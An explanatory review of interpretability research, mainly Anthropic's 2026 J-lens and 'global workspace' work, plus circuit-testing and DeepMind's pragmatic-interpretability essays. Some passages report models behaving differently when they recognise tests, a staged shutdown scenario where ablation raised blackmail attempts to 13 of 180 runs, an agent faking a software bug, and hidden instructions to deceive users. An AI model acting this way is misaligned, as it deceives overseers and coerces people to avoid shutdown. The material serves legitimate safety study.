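Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, the test can't show which algorithm a network uses. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map will match the two, under assumptions they consider reasonable. The most important assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations and compute *left* itself. It can also output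 new activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the algorithm would be in the map, much as the dog-head detector was in the probe.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. On the matching task, linear maps for *left* and *right* worked worse in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network used these variables. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so they gave no such indication of location. In a network with random weights, the most complicated maps still predicted over 80% of the answers.

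They then tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task, using an algorithm that checks the order of the names. The nonlinear maps reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, a complicated map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. A linear map fitted almost perfectly only after training had finished.

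These results show how much the conclusions of studies that use linear maps depend on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly, though they don't discredit those studies. Flexible maps can also fail in practice. On the matching task, one algorithm simply stored the first item for later, and even the nonlinear maps predicted only about half of its answers. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small.

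A useful safeguard is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. If the algorithm fits equally well there, the fit is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. Correct predictions on a new kind of input are also more convincing than on more examples like those used to train the map. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on held-out examples, and the maps still scored perfectly on random models.

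### Double dissociation and fair controls

Suppose that ablating head A lowers a model's accuracy in arithmetic from 90% to 50%, but in translation only from 90% to 88%. Head A might have a function specific to arithmetic, or arithmetic might just be more fragile, so that almost any damage would harm it more. Ablating another head, B, can help rule out the latter. If that lowers accuracy in translation to 55% but in arithmetic only to 87%, neither task is simply more fragile than the other. Such a pair of results is called a *double dissociation*. The earlier comparison of function-vector heads and induction heads had roughly this form.

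Researchers can find a double dissociation and still be wrong about what the parts do. In the games console, disabling some transistors stops only Donkey Kong, and disabling others stops only Space Invaders. This clean double dissociation shows that the two games depend on partly different things, but not that either group of transistors is a component for playing a particular game. To identify those differences, researchers need tasks that differ in a single operation.

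Controls matter for the same reason. A fair control has to match the part in activation strength as well as in size and type, as with the language localiser.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these comparisons into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples.
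- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on an example should have no relation to how well the intact model does.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. To judge this, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. A real connection should matter more than at least 90% of these.

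They applied the three tests to six circuits. Two came from models that researchers had built from known programs, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models. In very small models, an induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only the minimality test. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for the name task and one for choosing a plausible end year failed all three tests.

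The failures are less serious than they sound, because the circuits do contain something important. Shi and colleagues found that the two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits also did more harm than removing an equally large random set from the rest of the model. But the circuits' boundaries are poor. Removing about half of the connections in the end-year circuit, or a fifth of those in the name circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

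Independence may also be too strict for a claim about function. If the model has backup heads, a circuit can perform the whole task in normal use and still fail the test when researchers remove it. A circuit can also pass the equivalence or independence test because researchers used too few examples to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen.

They also found that removing the name circuit or the end-year circuit harmed performance more than removing the whole model. This happened only when they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, not when they replaced them with zeros. Replacing every activation with those from the altered prompt gives the model's normal run on that prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations mixes two conflicting runs. The drop in performance is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's importance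 unless researchers know what the replacement does.

None of these tests covers reuse, because testing for reuse requires a held-out task. A researcher should identify the part on one task, state its function, and then predict what it will do on another. Sen Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they tried their filter heads on new kinds of criteria.

### Whether prediction and control are enough

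In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers deceive themselves too easily without an objective measure of progress. It recommends *proxy tasks*, which give clear feedback now and stand in for a larger goal, such as detecting a model that hides its aims.

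The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. In the company's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The team did this without needing a full account of how the model recognises tests. Nanda stresses that this simple form of steering worked better than more complex methods.

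The DeepMind team also criticises its own past work. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. It says it learned more from testing the prediction that probes built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. For projects that aim to explain something, the team accepts as a proxy task any falsifiable prediction that follows from the explanation. According to the same essay, Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not for guiding the research. His team explores whatever seems interesting until it understands what is happening, then looks for a task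 that confirms its understanding.

Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that researchers will pursue high scores instead of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it explains anything. One reader commenting on the DeepMind essay doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their discoveries would be useful. The DeepMind team concedes that curiosity-driven work may produce the largest breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do.

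For claims about functional components, control is the weaker of the two substitutes. The patch in the three-unit network controlled the output perfectly but pointed to the wrong units, and an edit can change a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. Similarly, the rise from 0% to 8% shows that the direction affects how the model behaves in tests, but it would take further experiments to establish that the direction represents the recognition of tests and not something else that affects the same behaviour.

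A correct prediction is much stronger evidence for an account of a part's function when rival accounts predict different results. Testing predictions also doesn't require full reverse engineering. Researchers can establish that an attention head copies the selected item from a list without tracing every weight that influences the head, provided that they state which inputs the claim covers and test it across that range.

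The case for going beyond experiments is strongest when nobody can test the full range of inputs. Olah would like to show that a model will never lie or manipulate people, but an experiment on a sample of prompts can't establish its worst behaviour in situations no one has tried. For a small enough circuit, researchers can settle questions about behaviour mathematically from the weights. Olah hopes that a complete list of a model's features might one day extend this to the whole model, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

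## The evidence that language models have a shared internal workspace

The 2026 claim about working memory rests mainly on one long paper from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude models contain a small set of representations that many parts of the network share. Each one stands for a word the model could say but often doesn't. The model uses these representations to answer questions about what it is thinking of and to reason in several steps, but much of its routine processing doesn't use them.

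The name comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explain that the brain, on this theory, has many specialised processors that work largely on their own. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues took five properties from the theory and looked for representations that have them all:

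- The model can put them into words when asked.
- It can call them up or suppress them on instruction.
- It uses them for the intermediate steps of its reasoning.
- Different processes can use the same representation.
- Routine processing does not depend on them.

Their method searches only for the first property, so any of the other four could have been missing. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

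### From an activation to a list of words

A small change to one number in the residual stream at a middle layer *l* passes through the later layers and alters the numbers in the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these effects. Each entry gives the change in one last-layer number per unit of change in one number at layer *l*. For GPT-2 XL, the table would have 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns.

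Gurnee and colleagues calculate this table for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and take the average:

*J*ₗ = average over passages, *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t* of ∂*h*_last(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)

Here *t* is the position of the change and *t*′ is the position of the effect. (For Sonnet 4.5 they stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes adds noise.) The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then reads an activation *h* by multiplying it by this average table and passing the result through the model's own output matrix, *W*_U:

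lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token also has its own direction at layer *l*, called its J-lens vector, which is one row of *W*_U*J*ₗ. Moving an activation along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later.

A Jacobian from a single passage would mix this general tendency with effects specific to that passage. For example, strengthening the representation of a spider makes "8" more likely when the question is how many legs a spider has, and "spider" more likely when the question is what spins webs. Averaging over unrelated passages mostly removes the effect on "8", which depends on the question, but keeps the tendency to say "spider", which recurs.

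An older method, the logit lens, applies the output matrix directly to the middle layer. This is the same as replacing *J*ₗ with the identity matrix, which assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. That assumption is reasonable only near the end of the network. On one question whose answer was "red", the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" before layer 58, on the depth scale of 0 to 100 that Gurnee and colleagues use.

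The tuned lens, which fits a linear map to predict the model's final output, gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and skipped Mars. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) explains that a map fitted this way learns everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions the model has not reached yet. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing.

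Nanda also explains why it matters to measure effects at later positions. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves facts about him, such as that he played basketball, before the text shows whether they will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could easily come up soon. Versions of the J-lens that measure effects only at the current position do little better than the logit lens on the paper's tests.

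The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce any activation. To define a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues allow only sparse, nonnegative combinations. They usually set the limit at 25 vectors because about that many are active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers. J-space is the set of all points these combinations can produce. The nearest point in J-space to an activation is its J-space component, and the rest is the remainder. After subtracting what random vectors would explain, the J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

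This is a fixed procedure, so researchers can identify J-space without first deciding that it is a workspace. The same neurons carry both the J-space component and the remainder.

### Exchanging one concept for another

Most of the experiments exchange two concepts and leave everything else in the activation alone. Let *V* be the matrix whose columns are the J-lens vectors of the two concepts. The swap has two steps:

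- *c* = *V*⁺*h*, where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V* and *c* lists how much of each vector the activation contains
- *h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*), where σ exchanges the two numbers in *c*

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, the vector for "spider" was (1, 0), the vector for "ant" was (0.6, 0.8), and the activation was (3.3, 0.4). Since

3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.3, 0.4),

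the activation contains 3 of spider and 0.5 of ant. Exchanging these numbers gives

0.5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 2.4).

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. Measuring how far the activation points along each vector would give 3.3 for spider and 2.3 for ant, which greatly overstates the amount of ant. A real model has thousands of other dimensions, and the swap doesn't change anything at right angles to the two vectors.

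### Report and deliberate control

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this with 14 categories, choosing only replacements that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement reached the top five answers in 88% of trials.

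This result was close to guaranteed, since a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes a word more likely. More surprisingly, the effect can be delayed. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and they added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model did not mention lightning until its reply reached the point where it had to name the thought. Across 100 concepts, the model named the inserted one in most trials. However, the researchers had written the start of the reply, including a claim to have detected something, so the experiment tests whether the model can name an inserted concept, not whether it notices one.

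In a test of deliberate control, Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top word in the J-lens was "orange" in several layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in progressively later layers.

The target concept almost never appeared in J-space when the prompt didn't mention it. On the citrus and arithmetic kinds of task, it appeared in most trials when the prompt mentioned it without an instruction, and only slightly more often when the prompt told the model to focus on it. When the prompt told the model not to think about the concept, it appeared about as often as when the prompt only mentioned it. It appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task, and this is the best evidence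 of control in these trials.

Another experiment avoids the problem because the prompt never names the concept. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared in the J-lens at three positions in the same passage. The model must have had the information in both cases, so the question seems to have determined whether that information entered J-space.

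Instructions also seem to affect J-space much more than the rest of the activation. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. The instruction hardly changed the reading of a Python-code probe with its J-space component removed, although real Python code changed it a great deal. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capitalisation, using 24 texts for each.

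### Steps that the model never writes down

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

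The swap was tested on 50 two-step questions, each with a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors worked substantially less often in all three models.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. If the vector for "spider" overlapped with the vector for "8", so that the animal swap inserted part of the new answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Nanda considers a subtler alternative, in which the model gets "Paris" by combining a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities, without ever representing France as a step. He thinks the timing makes this unlikely in Claude, but in some of the prompts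 he tried on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer worked about equally well.

The rhyming experiment is harder to explain this way. After "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and Sonnet 4.5 ended that line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so it depended on a word the model had not written yet.

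The most precise predictions come from arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 gave 21, then 42, then 49 as the top reading in successively later layers. The researchers also estimated each value's direction without the lens, by comparing average activations, and found that changing a value altered the answer at the same depths. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. A vector that only pushed the model towards saying a certain number could not have both effects. Swapping the original 4 or 17 changed almost nothing, so the model apparently does the first addition outside J-space.

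### The J-space component against the remainder

These swaps show that J-space matters, but a direction outside it might matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens and split each into the part inside J-space and the part outside it.

For the report experiment, the researchers recorded the activation when the model was about to answer "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, so they scaled this component and the remainder to the same size before using them. For two-step reasoning, they averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same intermediate answer in different words and asked different questions about it. The J-space component typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance in this experiment,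 and they tested it on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Report: replacement among the top five answers | Reasoning: new answer became first choice |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder affects the answer mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into J-space. When the researchers prevented this, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

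The report experiment scaled the components to equal size before comparing them in the first column. A component with 6% to 7% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the researchers enlarged it roughly fourfold relative to the whole vector. The comparison shows that the model's report is much more sensitive to changes along J-space directions than to changes of the same size along others, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its original strength. The first column's result also follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The reasoning results are more informative, since the model has to use the swapped concept to find a different word.

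### One edit, several questions

A shared representation should also work for more than one purpose. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's representation of France for that of China, making the same change for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, adds a question about the currency, to which the model answered "Yuan".

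The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind and 192 swaps. The right answer for the replacement became the model's top answer in 76 swaps (40%), or 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the size of the change. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, month swaps sometimes worked, animal swaps rarely did, and none of the 48 number swaps did.

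Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly active in J-space. The model may work with small numbers outside J-space, which would be a limit on what the workspace does. Or it may represent them along directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match, which would be a fault in the lens. The successful swaps of 21 and 42 show that J-space can hold some numbers during a calculation.

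The country result nearly meets the definition of reuse, since one structure supplies the same information to several kinds of lookup. But "France" is a word in these prompts, and the researchers made the edit at every position. Replacing the word would also change all the answers, whether or not the model had a workspace. The case for a workspace is stronger if similar edits leave other uses of the same information unchanged.

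### What the model can do without J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested a model on eight passages in various languages. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question about it. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when continuing the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, but replacing it changed the output only when the model had to name the language or look something up from it.

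Redundancy may be part of the explanation. The model could work out how to continue a Spanish passage from any of its many Spanish words, and the swap did not alter the activations at those words. The model has fewer other clues when it is asked to name the language.

Line length gives a cleaner comparison because a model can track it without having it in J-space. To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. In 11 passages, numbers rarely appeared in the J-lens while the model was continuing the text. They appeared more often when the model was asked how long the line was, and more often still when it was asked for the first letter of that number's name. For one passage, the model answered "46" and "F". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties in J-space changed these answers to "65" and "S" but did not change where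 the model broke its lines.

The broadest test removes whatever is in J-space. At each position, the researchers took the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They spared any words among the ten likeliest outputs, so that they would not simply delete the next word. They ablated three ranges of layers and measured Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks:

- **Almost no loss, even with the widest range:** multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable, and finding an answer in a passage.
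- **Worse than an intact Haiku 4.5:** decoding a simple cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-step questions, translation and writing sonnets.
- **Dependent on written reasoning:** school mathematics problems, where the model lost much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the first group as tasks that need only shallow classification, comparison or recall. But the model also answers differently in the first two groups: it chooses an option or copies words from the text in the first, and mostly has to produce its own words in the second. J-lens vectors promote words that the model may say later, so removing them could make it harder to produce an answer even if the reasoning is intact. The trivia results give the most reason to doubt the shallow-task interpretation, because many trivia questions need only one fact,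 yet the model did badly on them while keeping its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Asking the same questions in both formats would help separate the two explanations.

The mathematics result is better evidence about reasoning because the problems were the same in both conditions. The ablation suggests that, as expected, a model relies less on holding intermediate results internally when it can write them down.

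Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that one could define an automatic task for a language model as one that does not need J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need J-space would then be true by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need J-space.

One experiment resembles a double dissociation between layers. It used 63 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a mention of croissants and the Louvre for France. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens concept "France" from layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the concept from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say France in either case, which hurt performance on the first task but improved it on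 the second. The concept therefore helps the model suppress a word in the earlier layers and say it in the later ones.

Researchers can also ablate a chosen set of words. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early in the prompt. When researchers ablated these and related words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still declined to blackmail the executive in most runs, usually on ethical grounds.

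### The layers involved and their connections

J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. They become coherent at about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they mainly give the next word. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "workspace" for the layers in between. In these layers, the same word tends to stay near the top of the readings over several neighbouring positions, which suggests that it represents a topic or task and not just the current token.

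Because these measurements use the lens, the early layers might contain similar information that the lens fails to read. But one test without the lens also found a change at the same depth. When the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names, activations from about layer 38 onwards tended to settle on one country or the other.

If J-space is shared, many parts of the network should connect to it. The researchers fed single directions into the next MLP and measured the size of its output. In the workspace layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions that the preceding layer's neurons write produced outputs about as large as random directions did. The researchers also compared each neuron's weights with J-lens vectors and an equal number of neuron directions from adjacent layers. The closest match was a J-lens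 vector for 60% to 65% of neurons in the workspace layers, compared with about 15% in earlier layers.

Such measurements show which connections are strong but not how the network uses them. The researchers therefore ablated the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. The model then named an inserted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce this rate. Ablating the copying heads had little effect on ordinary text, changing the model's most likely next word at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. This is good evidence that certain heads carry J-space content to the positions where the model reports it.

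### Training a model on words it will not say

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then teaching it to say something in a given situation should change how it reasons there, even if nobody asks it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. Let the model work on 10,000 tasks, and stop each one at a random turn.
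2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the model write a reflection with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution in view, a document on how Claude should behave. Then delete the principles.
4. Train the model on the reflection alone, and not on anything it did during the task.

In the later tests, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections. The training might have taught the model only to write good reflections on request, in which case it would not have affected the results of these tests.

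After training, the model was more honest on two tests. In the first, it was given 27 long records of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and then faked one, and was asked for a progress report. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second, it was given 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user, and its score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more active in J-space before the model began to answer.

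Thousands of reflections on honesty might improve a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to J-space, so the improvement alone is weak evidence for a workspace. The researchers next ablated the J-lens vectors of the ethical and reflective words that had become more active:

| Test | Untrained model | Untrained, words ablated | Trained model | Trained, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
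| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement and did not affect the untrained model, as the theory predicts. The result on the second test is much weaker. The ablation made both models more deceptive and narrowed the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the effect depends on J-space words they had not selected, or on changes the lens cannot detect. Ablating an equal number of unrelated words that had also become more active would be a useful further control.

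### Limits of the lens

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it has no vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens. It can show "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a substitute, the template lens, by averaging a model's activations just before it would say each of about 12,700 words. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it tends to skip ahead to the answer.

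A list of words also leaves out how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether the model is counting a spider's legs or comparing a spider with something else. McCoy and colleagues found that networks can store words together with their roles, and a plain J-lens reading would not show that structure. Some readings make no sense, and the J-lens researchers do not know whether these are noise or real content that nobody recognises. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter J-space.

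Nanda regards J-space as a rough approximation of whatever the model uses, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and give many false positives. He thinks these errors matter more in interventions than in readings, because an ablation removes only part of a concept and a strong push along an imperfect vector also pushes the model in unintended directions.

### Later lenses and tests on open models

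Two later versions are meant to reduce the noise. One of them, the R-lens, uses simplified gradient rules like those in RelP, the method Li and Subramani compared with EAP-IG. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for open models, the R-lens leaves the model's forward computation unchanged and gives cleaner readings in early layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens in the October *Circuits Updates*. They found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the J-lens average, which weights every position equally. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The lens also uses the R-lens gradients and filters out spurious tokens. They report that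 it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still a single linear map at each layer, so researchers can use it to repeat the original experiments, including the number swaps that failed.

Anthropic released its code, and *jacobian lens* provides ready-made lenses for several open models. Nanda's replication is the most important so far because he works outside Anthropic and used another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic invited his review, but he reports reproducing the core claims independently. He is convinced that models have a space for intermediate variables, but is less sure about the finer details of its structure, which may not hold in other models.

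*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, describes a smaller check on Gemma 3 4B using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens gave "spiders" as its top reading in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The check reproduces the reading but does not test whether Gemma uses it.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports a negative result. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This agrees with the original paper, where the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token and the best at finding unspoken steps. The J-lens also did worse on the five tokens after that, which is harder to reconcile with the paper because its advantage is supposed to come from looking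 further ahead. The post used at most 150 passages to fit the lens, though Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough to beat the other lenses in Sonnet 4.5. They also say they do not know how the workspace changes with model size, so GPT-2 may be too small to have much of one. A researcher could test this by taking two-step questions that GPT-2 answers correctly, looking for the unspoken step and trying to swap it.

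## Whether the workspace deserves the name working memory

Gurnee and colleagues call J-space a global workspace. In *External commentary*, Anthropic's collection of invited replies from outside experts, Nanda describes what J-space approximates as a "working memory". He means that a model stores intermediate results there during a forward pass, one run through the layers to predict a token. Cognitive scientists use the term for something that lasts longer. For example, a person reciting a phone number backwards has to remember the digits after hearing them and reorder them. J-space fits Nanda's sense of the term well but the cognitive sense only in part.

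In the cognitive sense, working memory has five main properties:

- It holds an item after the input that supplied it has gone.
- People can change and combine the items as well as repeat them.
- It has room for only a few items at once.
- The items interfere, so holding one makes it harder to hold or work on another.
- A person's goals influence what enters it and what stays out.

### Why storage is not enough

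Every transformer stores information in its residual stream, and the software normally also caches the keys and values from earlier positions. Even an untrained transformer with random weights has both. If "working memory" meant only storage, every transformer would have one, and researchers could not use its presence to infer anything about what a model had learned.

The cache also doesn't fade within seconds, as the contents of human working memory do. An attention head can retrieve information from any earlier position if an earlier layer computed it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that J-space therefore doesn't have to carry everything forward. They compare this to a theory of human working memory in which temporary changes at synapses preserve an item while the neurons that represent it are inactive, until a cue reactivates them. In this comparison, J-space would hold the active items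 and the cache would hold the inactive ones. But a model can probably rely on its cache much more heavily than a person can rely on synaptic storage.

### Earlier candidates

A candidate for working memory that predates J-space comes from *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (2024). Traylor, Merullo and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks designed to study human working memory and found that the networks learned a form of gating, which is control over what enters memory and what comes out. This suggests that a transformer can learn to control its memory. But these networks learned to do so from memory tasks, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text would do the same.

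Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model can represent someone's name or traits in two formats, or "slots", one for the person the text is currently discussing and one for people it mentioned earlier. When asked about this information explicitly, the model can use only the slot for the current person. This resembles working memory because the same fact can be accessible or inaccessible depending on whom the text is discussing, but a slot for the current person is narrower than a store for any kind of content. The word-and-role format that McCoy and colleagues tested keeps "cats chase dogs" distinct from "dogs chase cats", but it doesn't select a few items from everything the model represents.

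### Holding an item

J-space can contain a concept well after the words that introduced it. When Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence about the painting, "orange" was active in the middle of "crookedly", even though the instruction to think about citrus fruits came before the sentence.

Decisions can also appear in the workspace before the model acts on them. In one experiment, the prompt contained a history of the model's choices between A and B that ended with A, a statement that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both. Nanda finds this result particularly convincing because he sees no good reason for the model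 to represent the strategy at a full stop unless it will use that strategy later.

In both experiments, however, the input is still available. The instruction about citrus fruits stays in the prompt, and the model can retrieve it at every new position, as a person might keep glancing at a note instead of remembering it. Blocking attention to the instruction halfway through the copied sentence, as Christensen and colleagues did with descriptions of programs, would help show whether the concept persists without access to the instruction.

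The most relevant result is preliminary and appears in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They proposed a version of trace conditioning, a test in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. This learning can happen without awareness if the stimuli overlap in time, but it requires awareness if they are separated by a second or two.

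Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic research, suggested an equivalent test for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Ablating J-space impaired the model's completions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache give no figures for this result. A long gap may also make the task harder in general, so almost any damage would affect it more. And because "violin" remains in the text, the ablation may have disrupted the model's ability to retrieve the word rather than to hold it.

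### Working on what is held

The evidence for manipulation is better, at least in Claude. J-space contained the successive results 21, 42 and 49 as the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Gurnee and colleagues also found "doubled" there in Sonnet 4.5, so J-space can hold an operation as well as numbers. When they swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the model's answer changed to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

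Other parts of the network do the arithmetic. They read J-space's contents and write new ones, and the first addition seems to happen entirely outside it. This is a weak objection to calling J-space working memory, because psychologists also distinguish the items in working memory from the processes that act on them.

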